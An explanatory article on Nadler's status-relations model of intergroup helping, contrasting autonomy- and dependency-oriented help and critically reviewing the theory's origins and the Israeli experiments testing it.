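# Autonomy-oriented and dependency-oriented help between higher- and lower-status groups

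## What is the difference between autonomy-oriented and dependency-oriented help?

Social psychologists distinguish autonomy-oriented from dependency-oriented help by what recipients can do afterwards. Dependency-oriented help gives people the full solution to a problem, while autonomy-oriented help gives them a hint, a tool or some training so that they can do the rest themselves. Arie Nadler, a social psychologist at Tel Aviv University, used the distinction in his 2002 model of intergroup helping as status relations (the status-relations model), which covers help between groups of unequal status. According to the model, dependency-oriented help from a higher-status group tends to preserve its lead over a lower-status group, while autonomy-oriented help tends to narrow it.

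A pupil is stuck on a practice test question that asks how fast a train is going if it covers 150 kilometres in two and a half hours. If the teacher tells her the answer is 60 kilometres per hour, she gets the mark, but she will be just as stuck when asked the speed of a bus that covers 200 kilometres in four hours. The teacher can instead ask her how far the train travels in one hour. This takes longer and may not work, because the pupil still has to see that she must divide. If it does work, she can probably solve the bus question too.

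Nadler (2002), in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, defined dependency-oriented help as giving the recipient the full solution and autonomy-oriented help as giving the tools to reach one. Nadler and Halabi (2006), in *Intergroup Helping as Status Relations*, added that autonomy-oriented help is partial and temporary. Both papers also link each kind of help to a judgement of the recipient. A helper who gives the full solution treats the recipient as unable to contribute to it, while a helper who gives a hint expects the recipient to manage with the right tools.

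These features usually go together, but they don't have to. A diligent pupil can learn the method from a complete worked solution, and a driver who pays a mechanic to replace a clutch gets a full solution without anyone thinking less of them. How recipients react seems to depend largely on whether they believe they could have done the job themselves. Nadler and Halabi argue that people who believe they could have will find a ready-made solution at odds with their view of themselves, whereas people who agree that they cannot cope may accept it readily. Cash and goods are harder to classify, since the same money can buy a meal or a training course.

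### Where the distinction came from

The distinction between the two kinds of help comes from research on how children learn. Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed two kinds of help seeking in 1981 and restated the distinction in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (1985). Earlier researchers had mostly treated asking for help as a sign of dependence that a well-socialised child grows out of, and had studied its drawbacks, such as embarrassment, lost self-esteem and having to admit inadequacy. Nelson-Le Gall thought they had neglected the drawbacks of not asking. A child who works on a problem for an hour without progress may look determined but may only be putting off having the attempt judged a failure. Asking can be a sensible way to cope with a difficulty, depending on what the child asks for.

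In what Nelson-Le Gall called executive, or dependency-oriented, help seeking, a child wants someone else to solve the problem. In instrumental, or mastery-oriented, help seeking, the child wants to learn how to solve it and asks for only as much help as that takes. Children who are good at instrumental help seeking also turn down help when they can manage alone. Nelson-Le Gall considered executive requests reasonable when a problem is far beyond the learner, but worried about learners who continue to rely on others for more help than they need. Asking well also takes some knowledge, because pupils have to know enough to notice what they are missing. A hint presumably also helps little unless they can connect it to something they already know.

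The distinction also draws on *Models of helping and coping* (Brickman, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 1982), which separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for solving it. A person may be responsible for both, for neither, only for the cause, or only for the solution, which gives four models of helping. The last column of the table below shows how each model applies to the stuck pupil.

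| Model | Responsible for the problem? | Responsible for the solution? | What the person supposedly needs | The stuck pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Yes | Yes | Motivation | "Try harder." |
| Compensatory | No | Yes | Power | A hint, or the lesson she missed |
| Medical | No | No | Treatment | The answer |
| Enlightenment | Yes | No | Discipline | Supervised study under strict rules |

Brickman and colleagues argued that each set of assumptions affects the competence, status and well-being of the people concerned, and that helpers who choose the wrong set undermine their own help. Autonomy-oriented help fits best in the compensatory row, where the helper supplies the missing means and leaves the solution to the recipient. Dependency-oriented help is closest to the medical row. The fit is loose because Nadler's distinction does not depend on who caused the problem. A teacher's hint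 is autonomy-oriented help whether the pupil was ill last week or asleep in class.

Nadler distinguished autonomy-oriented from dependency-oriented helping in publications of 1997 and 1998, and the 2002 paper presents the distinction as consistent with Nelson-Le Gall's view of help seeking. Nelson-Le Gall's terms describe what the person asking wants, while Nadler's also cover what the helper gives. The help given can differ from the help wanted, as when a pupil asks how to do a sum and the teacher says "sixty". On the seeker's side, Komissarouk and Nadler (2014), in *"I" Seek Autonomy, "We" Rely on Each Other*, contrast asking in order to learn how to fix a problem with asking a helper to fix it. *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* presents a questionnaire that measures these two kinds of help seeking as lasting personal styles.

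### Giving as a sign of rank

None of this explains why help should matter to the standing of groups. Nelson-Le Gall came close to addressing this question when writing about classrooms. Asking a teacher for help fits the role of pupil, but a pupil may fear that it looks like a failure to learn from the lesson. Asking a tutor who is the same age or younger can be even harder for the pupil, because it goes against expectations about who teaches whom.

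Anthropologists had made a broader version of the point much earlier. In *The Gift*, a 1925 French essay, Marcel Mauss described the potlatch, a ceremony among peoples of north-western North America in which chiefs gave away or destroyed goods they had stored for a long time, even throwing valuable copper objects into the sea. Mauss thought the ceremony settled who ranked above whom, writing that "To give is to show one's superiority". Those who accepted gifts and did not repay them with something extra became clients of the giver. Mauss saw traces of the same logic in modern Europe, where a gift not yet repaid lowers the person who accepted it and charity wounds those who receive it. The anthropologist Mary Douglas opened a foreword to a later edition of *The Gift* by observing that people praise charity as a virtue but know that it hurts.

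For Mauss, the recipient of a gift escaped subordination by giving something back. Nadler also allows for this, suggesting that members of lower-status groups may accept help more easily within a long-term relationship in which both sides give. Autonomy-oriented help offers another way out that Mauss's gifts did not, because recipients who have learned how to solve a problem don't need help with it again.

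Nadler, Halabi and Harpaz-Gorodeisky (2007), in *Inter-Group Helping as Status Organizing Processes*, name the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville as a second forerunner. They read him as observing that a ruling class dominates the underprivileged by assisting them. This does not quite match the passage in *Democracy in America*, where the shepherd is the government and the flock is a whole people, whose will is "softened, bent, and guided" instead of broken. In lines quoted in the Mises Institute's *Alexis de Tocqueville*, the government takes it upon itself alone to secure people's gratifications and watch over their fate. Tocqueville therefore supports the idea that care can make people passive without force, but Mauss better supports the idea that one social group keeps its lead over another in this way.

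### Why people care how their group compares

To extend his argument from chiefs and almsgivers to groups in general, Nadler relied on social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed at the University of Bristol. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) assume that people want to think well of themselves. Part of anyone's self-image comes from the groups they belong to, and people judge a group mostly by comparing it with other groups. They therefore want their own group, the ingroup, to come out ahead of the outgroup with which they compare it, provided that the outgroup is a relevant rival and the difference is one that people value.

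Tajfel and Turner define status as the result of such comparisons, a ranking by prestige, and distinguish it from wealth and power, which a group can own. Nadler uses power and status almost interchangeably. This looser usage suits the study of help, because a group that is able to help another generally has more resources as well as more esteem. Here, higher-status and lower-status groups are groups that differ in power, resources or esteem on some dimension that both recognise.

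How much a low ranking hurts depends partly on status stability and status legitimacy. Status stability is how far people believe the ranking will last. Tajfel and Turner give the example of two football teams that finish first and second in their league. Nobody disputes which ranks higher, but the rivalry is as keen as ever when the new season begins because the order could change. When people see a ranking as fixed, those at the bottom may hardly compare themselves with those at the top. Status legitimacy is how far people believe the ranking is deserved. A group that loses a contest it considers fair may accept the result and even think more highly of the winner.

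Nadler (2002) tends to treat the perceived legitimacy and stability of an inequality together, reasoning that people who see it as illegitimate will also see it as unstable. They often do, but people can accept a football league's rankings as fair without expecting them to last, and the victims of a hierarchy could think it unjust yet be unable to imagine it ending.

People also differ in how permeable they take the boundary between the groups to be, meaning how easily one person can cross it. Someone who believes that talent, hard work or luck can carry a person into the higher group faces a different choice from someone born into a caste. Tajfel and Turner describe three responses to belonging to a group that ranks low:

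- Individual mobility is leaving, or at least distancing oneself from the group. It can improve one person's position and does nothing for the group's, and if many people try it the group loses the solidarity it would need to act together.
- Social creativity is changing the comparison. Members may pick a new dimension on which they do better, or compare themselves with a group that is worse off, or put a new value on an old trait, as the slogan "Black is beautiful" did. The group's access to jobs, housing or money may stay exactly as it was.
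- Social competition is trying to overturn the ranking itself. It is likeliest when people cannot leave, and think the ranking both unfair and open to change.

The third response matters most for help, because a group trying to show that it is another group's equal finds it awkward to accept that group's solutions to its problems. Nadler argues that receiving help from an outgroup can suggest that the ingroup is dependent and therefore inferior. Psychologists call information or treatment that implies this a social identity threat. Higher-status groups can be threatened too. When their rank starts to look insecure, they risk losing a favorable comparison, and Tajfel and Turner expected them to look for new ways to distinguish themselves.

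### When help between two people is help between groups

Most help passes between individuals, so the theory needs a way to tell when their group memberships matter. Tajfel and Turner placed social encounters on a scale, with old friends or a husband and wife, who treat each other as individuals, near one end and soldiers from opposing armies in a battle, who treat each other almost entirely as members of a side, near the other. Pure cases probably don't exist at either end. The sharper the conflict between two groups, the more their members treat each other as group members rather than as individuals.

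Nadler took the test from self-categorisation theory, a companion to social identity theory that Turner and others published in 1987. An encounter counts as one between groups when the two people's group memberships are salient, meaning prominent in their minds at the time. Suppose the pupil's helper is an older girl from a wealthier school. If the two are neighbours who have known each other for years, the answer "sixty" comes from a friend. If she arrives in her school's uniform on a scheme to help the struggling school down the road, the same answer may come across as one school helping another. Some divisions are so prominent that people seldom forget them. Nadler and Halabi cite Suleiman's observation that Arab and Jewish citizens of Israel experience their meetings as encounters between groups even when only two people are talking.

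How much this affects a person depends on ingroup identification, which is how strongly their sense of self is tied to the group. Tajfel and Turner insist that people must have made the membership part of how they see themselves, and that being classed as members by outsiders isn't enough. A pupil who barely thinks of herself as belonging to her school has little reason to be bothered on its behalf.

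Who starts the exchange also matters. Nadler and Halabi use the term assumptive help, taken from a 1996 paper by Schneider, Major and colleagues, for help given without a request because the helper assumes the recipient needs it. Whether help is assumptive is separate from whether it is dependency-oriented, since a teacher can offer an unrequested hint and a pupil can ask outright for the answer. When the teacher steps in unasked, the teacher rather than the pupil has decided that the pupil is stuck. If the pupil could have done the question herself, even a hint may carry some of the insult of a full solution.

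## How could help keep one group above another?

Giving a group a full solution can preserve the helpers' lead because it leaves the recipients no closer to catching up and because accepting it can look like admitting that the helpers rank higher. Nadler based the status-relations model on two premises that combine these effects.

The first premise is social identity theory's claim that people want to think well of their groups. Help from an outgroup can threaten this positive social identity, and one defence is to refuse the help. Giving help can also make the helpers proud of their own group.

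The second premise is that groups can assert, accept or challenge their rank by giving, seeking and refusing help. Regularly helping another group shows that the helper has resources to spare, and the other group shows that it needs them if it takes the help willingly. Onlookers seem to draw this conclusion. In *The Impact of Intergroup Helping on Third Parties' Perceptions of Group Reputation* (2017), observers found a group that offered help more attractive than the other group and allocated more resources to it. This suggests that helping can raise a group's standing, but it doesn't show that helpers intend this or that recipients feel demeaned.

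Nadler and colleagues also explain why a group might defend its position by helping rather than discriminating. Help is socially approved, so it is harder to object to than discrimination, which openly asserts power and can be openly opposed. Similarly, a lower-status group can refuse help to express discontent without confronting anyone.

### What the model predicts

The predictions depend on whether people see the hierarchy as secure (stable and legitimate) or insecure (unstable and illegitimate). The table combines the 2002 model with details from its 2007 revision.

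| Hierarchy | What the higher-status group offers | What the lower-status group accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Dependency-oriented help when the other group needs it | Dependency-oriented help, which its members also seek |
| Insecure | More dependency-oriented help, including help that nobody requested or needed | Autonomy-oriented help, or help within a lasting relationship in which both sides give |

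Suppose a wealthy school sends its older pupils to tutor at a struggling school nearby. If everyone thinks the wealthy school earned its better results and will keep getting them, a pupil at the struggling school who is told the answer, "sixty", learns nothing unwelcome about her own school. She gets the mark, and her pride suffers little. Nadler reasons that people in this position have already accepted their lower status, so getting a full solution helps them more than depending on someone else for it hurts them.

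Now suppose that the struggling school has been catching up for years and that its pupils blame the remaining gap on unfair funding. The answer would still earn them the same mark, but accepting it from the other school conflicts with their hope of proving that they are its equals. A hint conflicts less with that hope because the pupil still solves the problem and may need less help next time. Nadler accepts that some people need help too badly to refuse it, and expects them to look for a less demeaning form.

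The wealthy school's pupils also have more at stake when its lead looks insecure. Hints could help the other school catch up, whereas giving answers looks generous but leaves the gap in skill unchanged. Psychologists call this defensive helping. But the model predicts dependency-oriented help from the higher-status group in both rows of the table, differing only in amount, so a tutor handing out answers is poor evidence that the tutor feels threatened. An observer would need to know whether the tutor gave fewer answers when the school's lead looked safe.

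Nadler also expects members of higher-status groups to be reluctant to take help from a lower-status group, but less so if they need it badly, if it is autonomy-oriented, or if it concerns something that matters little to their identity. They might gladly let someone from that group pull their car out of the mud but balk at taking financial advice from the same person.

In 2007 Nadler and colleagues expanded the description of help to include whether the recipient asked for it and how hard the problem was. Giving people the answer to an easy question without being asked implies that they are chronically dependent and can't manage even simple things. If they ask for help with a hard question and get a hint, that implies only a temporary need. Nadler and colleagues expect a higher-status group defending its lead to give help that implies chronic dependence, and a lower-status group seeking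 equality to accept only help that implies a temporary need.

The revision also made ingroup identification a third factor, alongside the security of the hierarchy and the kind of help. People who identify strongly with their group have more reason to defend it. In a higher-status group, they should give more dependency-oriented help when the group's lead is insecure. In a lower-status group, they should be the most reluctant to accept such help. People who identify weakly may respond to the same threat by loosening their ties to the group. In one of the 2006 experiments by Nadler and Halabi, news of a narrowing gap made pupils less willing to ask for full solutions only when the experimenters had also strengthened their identification with their school.

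### Care in exchange for rank

Nadler and colleagues use the term "social barter" for the steady help that a higher-status group gives a lower-status group in a secure hierarchy. The higher-status group provides care, and in return the lower-status group accepts the hierarchy and its own place in it as legitimate. Their example is relations between men and women in past centuries, when men provided for women's material needs and women, by accepting the arrangement, made men's higher status look legitimate.

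The exchange makes inequality look better to both groups. The higher-status group can think of itself as a provider rather than an oppressor, and the lower-status group can take the care it receives as a reason to think the system is fair. If that care doesn't come, Nadler and colleagues expect the lower-status group to demand it angrily from the higher-status group. The lower-status group may still accept its position even when these demands look rebellious, because it is insisting on being looked after.

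They think this apparent harmony may greatly disadvantage the lower-status group. Anyone who challenges a group that provides care risks looking ungrateful, which makes the hierarchy harder to change than one maintained by open force. They therefore expect discontent to appear first as growing reluctance to accept help, or as requests for training instead of finished solutions, since both are safer than demanding equality outright.

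This account of how paternalism lasts is plausible, but the historical example does not show that the barter took place. A woman with no income of her own may have relied on her husband's support because she had no alternative. Her acceptance would have helped keep the hierarchy in place, but it would not be evidence that she thought it fair.

### Manipulation or ingratitude?

The exchange breaks down when the lower-status group stops accepting its rank and the higher-status group goes on helping as before. Nadler and colleagues give the example of joint projects between Israelis and Palestinians, many of which began after the two sides signed the first Oslo agreement in 1993. The organisers of such projects hope that former enemies who work towards a common goal will learn to trust each other. The Palestinians often resented depending on Israeli technology and resources, which they found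 degrading. The Israelis saw their help as generous cooperation and were often baffled and offended when their partners declined it.

According to the model, the conflict was partly built into the projects. Peace-building was supposed to lead to relations between equals, but in the day-to-day work one side supplied the expertise and the other received it. The higher-status group may then see a refusal as ingratitude, and the lower-status group may see a renewed offer as an attempt to keep control. The projects illustrate this pattern but don't test it, because Palestinians had other reasons to be wary of Israeli partners in the 1990s, and someone who distrusts a partner's intentions may turn down help without thinking about status.

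Distrust and concern about rank are hard to separate in practice. In *When intergroup helping helps intergroup relations*, Halabi, Dovidio and Nadler examined whether trust in the higher-status group can soften the resentment that its help often causes. They first studied Arab citizens of Israel who were offered help by a Jewish citizen. If trust does soften the resentment, recipients are responding partly to what they think the helper wants. An answer from a trusted helper leaves them just as dependent, but they have less reason to see it as a bid for control.

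Members of a higher-status group can evidently see a self-serving motive in a kind act by their own side, just as recipients can. In *Group apology under unstable status relations*, Shnabel, Halabi and SimanTov-Nachlieli used the upheavals of the Arab Spring to make relations between Jews and Arabs in Israel seem unstable, then asked people about an apology by the Israeli prime minister to the Arab minority. Both Arab and Jewish participants saw the apology as insincere and intended to serve the Jews. However, an apology isn't help, and the Jewish participants were judging a politician's gesture, which may be easier to distrust than one's own.

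Nadler and colleagues recommend that both groups discuss what help they want before a programme begins, because the higher-status group often designs it alone. In the joint projects, this might have meant asking the Palestinian partners whether they wanted finished systems or training to build their own.

### Where the model applies

Nadler limits the model to encounters in which people's group memberships are salient, and says it covers only one aspect of help between groups. The model is compatible with altruism. A tutor might give a pupil the full answer out of kindness, or because the tutor is short of time. This would still leave the pupil dependent, but it would be weak evidence that the tutor wanted to keep the pupil's school at a lower status.

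Nadler and Halabi suggest that similar processes operate between individuals of unequal power, such as managers and employees. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Status Threat or Grateful Reciprocity?*, applied the idea to the workplace in a survey of 252 employees in China. Those who received more help with their tasks tended to feel that their status was under threat, and employees who felt this threat reported giving colleagues more dependency-oriented help and less autonomy-oriented help a week later. But after controlling for the threat, Wu and colleagues found that people who had received more help also tended to give more autonomy-oriented help, which they suggest may reflect gratitude or a wish to return the favour. A survey of this sort can't establish causes, but its results fit the view that concern about status is one of several responses to help.

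### When fairness and stability come apart

A hierarchy can seem fair or unfair and stable or unstable, but Nadler considers only hierarchies that seem both fair and stable or both unfair and unstable. Nadler and colleagues later defended this pairing by quoting Tajfel's view that instability makes a hierarchy look less legitimate and that illegitimacy contains the seeds of instability. They also recognised that instability and unfairness could affect a higher-status group differently. People who fear losing their lead feel anxious about status, while people who think their lead is unfair may feel collective guilt. Both feelings could lead them to help more, but presumably not always in the same way. A guilty group might want to pay for training that closes the gap, while an anxious group would want to keep the gap open.

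Members of a lower-status group face a hard choice when the hierarchy seems unfair but unlikely to change, because refusing help would leave them worse off and probably wouldn't improve their group's position. Chernyak-Hai, Halabi and Nadler (2014), in *Justified dependency*, studied this situation among Arab participants in Israel. They varied how stable the hierarchy between Arabs and Jews seemed, and measured how much each participant tended to see the existing social order as just. Participants who saw the hierarchy as both just and stable preferred dependency-oriented help from Jews, as the model predicts. Those less inclined to see the order as just sought little help from Jews overall, but were somewhat willing to seek autonomy-oriented help when the hierarchy seemed stable.

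This last result doesn't fit the table well. A sense of injustice was apparently enough to make people reluctant to accept help even when they had no prospect of change, so stability alone does not make a hierarchy secure in the model's sense. The model also predicts that people will accept autonomy-oriented help in an unstable hierarchy, but here they accepted it in a stable one. Perhaps people accept useful help from the other group when they expect no change, but want nothing from that group when they expect change soon.

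The other combination missing from the table is a hierarchy that seems fair but open to change, like the football league, where the runners-up can move up but have no grievance. If they too refused their rivals' help, the prospect of change would be enough to explain refusal. Nadler and Halabi varied only stability, because earlier research had found that it affected lower-status groups' behaviour towards higher-status groups more than legitimacy did. We can therefore learn little from their results about how a sense of injustice contributes to refusal.

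### What would count against the model?

To test the model, researchers need to know how members of a lower-status group see the hierarchy before observing whether they accept help. Otherwise, any response could be made to fit, with accepting help taken as proof that people accept their rank and refusing it as proof that they want to change it. Nadler acknowledged that the first experiments with Jewish and Arab participants in Israel had not asked participants for their views of the hierarchy. The 2002 paper inferred from other research that Arab citizens saw their lower status as illegitimate and unstable.

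One prediction in those experiments failed. Nadler had expected Jewish participants to ask an Arab helper for less help than a Jewish one, but they asked both for about the same amount. Nadler suggested that they may not have felt their position was at risk, and called for a study that measured this. In 2007 Nadler and colleagues cited the same result as support for the model, because it suggested that the Arab participants' reluctance to ask a Jewish helper was not just a general dislike of asking outsiders. Both interpretations are reasonable, but because the experiments did not measure how secure the Jewish participants felt, a failed prediction could be reconciled with the model and later cited as support for it.

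Nadler and Halabi improved on this by giving participants different information about how stable the hierarchy was and then checking what they believed. As they acknowledge, people who hear that their group is catching up may also come to think more highly of it or feel closer to it, which leaves some doubt about whether stability explains the results. The order of the questions matters too. In the model, people accept help because they think the hierarchy is fair. But if receiving care makes a hierarchy seem fairer, people who are asked only after accepting help may call it fair because they accepted.

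Researchers also have to classify the help before they see how people react to it. If they could call a programme autonomy-oriented when people welcomed it and dependency-oriented when people resented it, no reaction would count against the model. For example, Nadler counts affirmative action, which gives disadvantaged groups better access to education and jobs, as autonomy-oriented, and cites opposition to it as indirect evidence that some people want to protect their group's lead. But the same paper reports critics' concern that these programmes mark their beneficiaries as incompetent, a kind of harm the model associates with dependency-oriented help.

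Some evidence about higher-status groups conflicts with a simple reading of the 2002 predictions. In *A wolf in sheep's clothing?*, Knab, Steffens and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in Germany and Israel about helping refugees or Arab citizens of Israel. People who felt more threatened were more willing to give dependency-oriented help if they thought those around them strongly favoured helping, but less willing if they saw little social pressure to help. Knab and colleagues conclude that threatened people use help to protect their rank mainly when others expect them to be helpful. This refinement is sensible and testable, but it means that threat alone does not predict more help.

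A strong test of the model's main claim about recipients would use members of a lower-status group who identify strongly with it and have already said that its rank is unfair and likely to change. Researchers would remind them of their group membership, then have a higher-status group offer them answers or hints. If they took the answers as readily as people who saw the hierarchy as secure, the claim would be wrong. If they refused hints as often as answers, the model would be wrong about how the kind of help matters. If they were just as reluctant to take answers from an outgroup of equal rank, they would probably be objecting to help from any outgroup.

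## When do members of lower-status groups refuse or resent help?

Members of a lower-status group are most likely to resent a full solution to a problem, or to go without it, when it comes from a higher-status group whose advantage seems to be shrinking. Those who identify strongly with their group react more sharply. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments in Israel. The evidence covers full solutions much more than hints, because only one of the four main experiments let people choose between the two.

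### Help across racial and national lines

*Social Stigma and the Potential Costs of Assumptive Help* (Schneider et al., 1996) reports an early American experiment in which a White student helped some Black and White students who had not asked for help or shown any sign of needing it. As the researchers predicted, Black students who received this help felt less competent than Black students who received none, and less competent than White students who received the same help. The researchers had also predicted a more depressed mood, but their abstract reports support only from the measure of competence.

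Nadler and Halabi later described the experiment as a comparison between White and Black helpers, in which Black students' self-esteem suffered more when the helper was White. The experiment's abstract, however, mentions only White helpers. A Black helper would have shown whether the Black students minded help from another group or any help they had not requested. The White students' milder reaction suggests the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

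Nadler describes a 1999 study by Samer Halabi in which 164 Arab high school pupils in Israel took what they believed was a knowledge test from the Ministry of Education. The experimenter introduced himself to some pupils as an Arab and to others as a Jew. In each case, he gave some pupils the answers to very difficult questions without being asked.

| Average rating | Jewish experimenter, no help | Jewish experimenter, help | Arab experimenter, no help | Arab experimenter, help |
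|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-worth | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Mood | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Worth as an Arab | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

On all three ratings, the effect of the help depended on who gave it. Pupils felt worse after getting answers from the Jewish experimenter and, if anything, better after getting them from the Arab one. Those who got no help felt at least as good with the Jewish experimenter as with the Arab one, so his presence alone does not explain why pupils felt worse after he helped them.

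Some of the separate comparisons are weaker. Psychologists conventionally call a difference significant when its p value is below .05, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. The drop in the pupils' sense of worth as Arabs did not meet this standard. Nadler reports that pupils' mood was significantly worse after help from the Jewish experimenter than after the same help from the Arab one, but his test result corresponds to a p of about .06.

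Declining to ask for help is different from resenting imposed help. In a 2000 study by G. Peleg, which Nadler also describes, 48 Arab and 48 Jewish female students took a similar test and could ask the experimenter for help. The Arab students averaged 4.6 requests when the experimenter was Arab and 2.1 when she was Jewish.

The gap among the Arab students may reflect less reluctance to depend on the higher-status group than it first appears to. The Jewish students' requests for help averaged about 2.9 whether the experimenter was Arab or Jewish. If that was the ordinary rate, about two-thirds of the gap came from Arab students asking an Arab experimenter for unusually large amounts of help, and the other third from their asking a Jewish experimenter for less than usual.

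### Unrequested answers when the gap might close

In 2006, Nadler and Halabi varied how stable the hierarchy looked, starting with two groups that existed only in the laboratory. They gave 67 Israeli undergraduates a perception test and told all of them that they were "specific perceivers", who supposedly have less integrative ability than "global perceivers". They told some students that people nearly always get the same result on a retest, and others that the result may change.

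Each student then tried 20 anagrams, with five seconds for each. They needed to solve ten to go on to a round with a large cash prize, but 12 of the anagrams were almost impossible. The experimenter told them that they had solved eight and that their partner, a global perceiver, had solved 14. He then brought half of the students a note from the partner, which read "It seems that you're having some difficulty—let me help" and gave four of the missing answers.

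The note was useful, since four more answers would have taken a student past the required ten. But students who received it rated their mood at 3.20 out of 7 when the hierarchy was unstable and 4.58 when it was stable. Students who received no note rated theirs at 4.10 and 4.80, respectively. Instability may therefore have lowered mood a little by itself, and the help seems to have lowered it further. Students helped in the unstable hierarchy also saw global perceivers as more aggressive and more alike. Nadler and Halabi suggest that these students felt the helper was forcing generosity on them.

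Of the thirteen students who wrote back to their partner, six had received help in the stable hierarchy, and they sent thanks or hopes of working well together. The three who had received help in the unstable hierarchy all wrote some version of "Thanks, but I can handle it myself". Nine messages are too few to analyse, but the three refusals illustrate the resentment.

Other results fit the model less well. When students divided an imaginary 3,000 shekels between a member of each group, 10 of the 16 who had received help in the unstable hierarchy favoured their own group, compared with 4 of the 17 in the stable one. But 8 of the 17 students in the unstable hierarchy who had received no help also favoured their own group, so the help can explain little of the favouritism there. Students who had received help also rated the other group lower on qualities such as honesty and ability, and this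 effect was no larger in the unstable hierarchy. Help from the other group may therefore cause some resentment even when people expect the hierarchy to last.

The next experiment used groups that mattered to people outside the laboratory. Its 71 participants, Arab high school pupils aged 16 and 17, read that Arab students scored lower than Jewish students on Israel's university entrance tests. Half read that the gap had stayed the same over the years, and the other half read that it was steadily narrowing. They then worked on 12 problems while the experimenter, who had introduced himself as either an Arab or a Jew, walked between the booths. After six minutes he discreetly pointed to the correct answers to four of the hard problems.

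When the helper was Jewish, pupils who had read about a narrowing gap were in a worse mood than those who had read about a constant one (4.26 compared with 5.48). They also rated Jews much lower (2.75 compared with 4.33). When dividing 1,000 shekels between Arab and Jewish schools, they gave the Arab schools an average of 554 shekels more, compared with 253 more among pupils who had read about a constant gap. When the helper was Arab, what pupils had read about the gap made no significant difference to any of these measures.

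Every pupil in this experiment got help, so we can't tell how they would have felt about a Jewish experimenter who gave none. After reading that their group was catching up, they might have found his presence uncomfortable even without the help. Halabi's earlier study makes this less likely, since pupils there were in good spirits with a Jewish experimenter who gave no answers, but that study did not vary the news about the gap. The experimenter did not know what each pupil had read, but he knew which identity he had claimed and may have behaved a little differently as a Jew than as an Arab.

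A third experiment, with 64 Arab pupils, tested whether ingroup identification makes such help more unpleasant. Half read about Arab contributions to medicine, mathematics and the arts, and the rest read a neutral passage. The experimenter again gave four unrequested answers. Pupils who had read about Arab achievements were in a worse mood when the helper was a Jew than when he was an Arab (4.34 compared with 5.39). Among those who read the neutral passage, the difference was much smaller (5.14 compared with 5.36).

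Critics could object that praising Arab culture makes pupils think their group ranks higher rather than making them feel closer to it. Nadler and Halabi answer that their final experiment strengthened identification with an article about pupils' commitment to their school instead, and got consistent results. But that article also praised the school, which weakens their answer.

### Answers, hints or nothing

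None of these three experiments offered hints, so we can't tell from them whether the participants would have minded hints less. Nadler and Halabi's fourth experiment offered hints and let pupils decide whether to ask. It comes closest to the example of the wealthy school whose pupils tutor at a struggling one nearby.

The participants were 56 pupils at a high school in northern Israel. They learned that researchers were comparing their school with a prestigious one in Haifa, which had better results. Half read that the difference had stayed the same for five years, and half that it had steadily narrowed. To strengthen identification with the school, the experimenters gave some pupils an article that praised it and described how committed its pupils and graduates were to it. The others read about environmental issues.

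Each pupil then had 60 seconds for each of five arithmetic problems, three of which had no solution. For each of those three, the pupil could ask a student at the Haifa school for the answer, ask for a hint, or do without help.

Nadler and Halabi published the average number of times that pupils asked for answers and went without help, but not the average for hints. Each pupil made three choices, so the average for hints is three minus the other two averages. Pupils in the last row of the table, for example, went without help 1.31 times on average and never asked for an answer, so they asked for a hint 1.69 times on average. The group sizes are those that fit the published averages and the total of 56.

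| What pupils read | Pupils | No help | Answer | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral article, constant gap | 15 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Neutral article, narrowing gap | 14 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 1.07 |
| Article praising their school, constant gap | 14 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Article praising their school, narrowing gap | 13 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 1.69 |

In the most striking result of the four experiments, thirteen pupils each faced three impossible problems and none asked the better school for an answer. News that the gap between the schools was narrowing had this effect only on pupils who had also read the article praising their own school.

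These pupils mostly replaced answers with no help rather than with hints, which is less favourable to the model. Compared with pupils who read the same article but heard that the gap was constant, they asked for 1.21 fewer answers on average, but for only 0.26 more hints. They went without help 0.95 more times, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the drop in requests for answers, even though they could have had a hint by asking.

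Among pupils who heard that the gap was narrowing, however, those who had read the article about their school asked for 1.43 fewer answers than those who had read the neutral article. They went without help 0.81 more times and asked for 0.62 more hints. Hints were also the most common choice among the 13 pupils who asked for no answers, accounting for 22 of their 39 decisions.

Pupils who felt close to a school that was catching up clearly preferred a hint to an answer. But they would have had little reason to refuse a hint from the better school if it had posed no threat to them. Perhaps they thought asking for any help would look weak. They may also have wanted to solve the problems themselves, and nothing important seems to have depended on the result. Pupils who needed to pass a real exam might have accepted a hint even if it hurt their pride.

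Nadler and Halabi concluded that the reluctance appeared only with dependency-oriented help. They did not test the hint scores, arguing that these could show no effect because the other two choices changed in opposite directions. That would be true only if the two changes were equal in size. Nadler and colleagues wrote in 2007 that requests for hints did not differ, but pupils who had read the article about their school asked for about 1.56 hints each and the others for about 1.10. With so few pupils, this difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if stronger identification makes hints more attractive.

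Every potential helper in this experiment attended the higher-status school, so we can't tell whether the pupils would have been just as unwilling to ask for answers from students at a school of equal status or from their own classmates.

### How firm are the numbers?

These experiments had only 13 to 18 people in each condition. With 17 people in each of two conditions, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is very large for social psychology.

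The model's predictions are harder still to test because they are interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, help should hurt more when the hierarchy is unstable. Two such interactions in the anagram experiment, for mood and for seeing the other group as aggressive, had F values of 3.80 and 3.70. (F compares the size of an effect with the ordinary variation between people in the same condition.) Nadler and Halabi report both at the .05 level, but they correspond to p values of about .056 and .059. They also measured perceived aggressiveness with a single question, which they separated from a longer scale after finding that it did not fit with the rest. They had a reason to expect an effect on perceived aggressiveness, since Schneider and colleagues had linked unrequested help to hostility towards the helper.

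Some predicted interactions were not statistically significant. In the anagram experiment, stability did not significantly change the effect of help on how students shared money. In the experiment on Arab identification, the interaction for mood had a p-value of .17. In both cases Nadler and Halabi still compared the specific groups their theory singled out. This is legitimate when researchers have planned the comparisons in advance, but finding a significant difference between one pair of groups and not between another doesn't show that the first difference is larger than the second.

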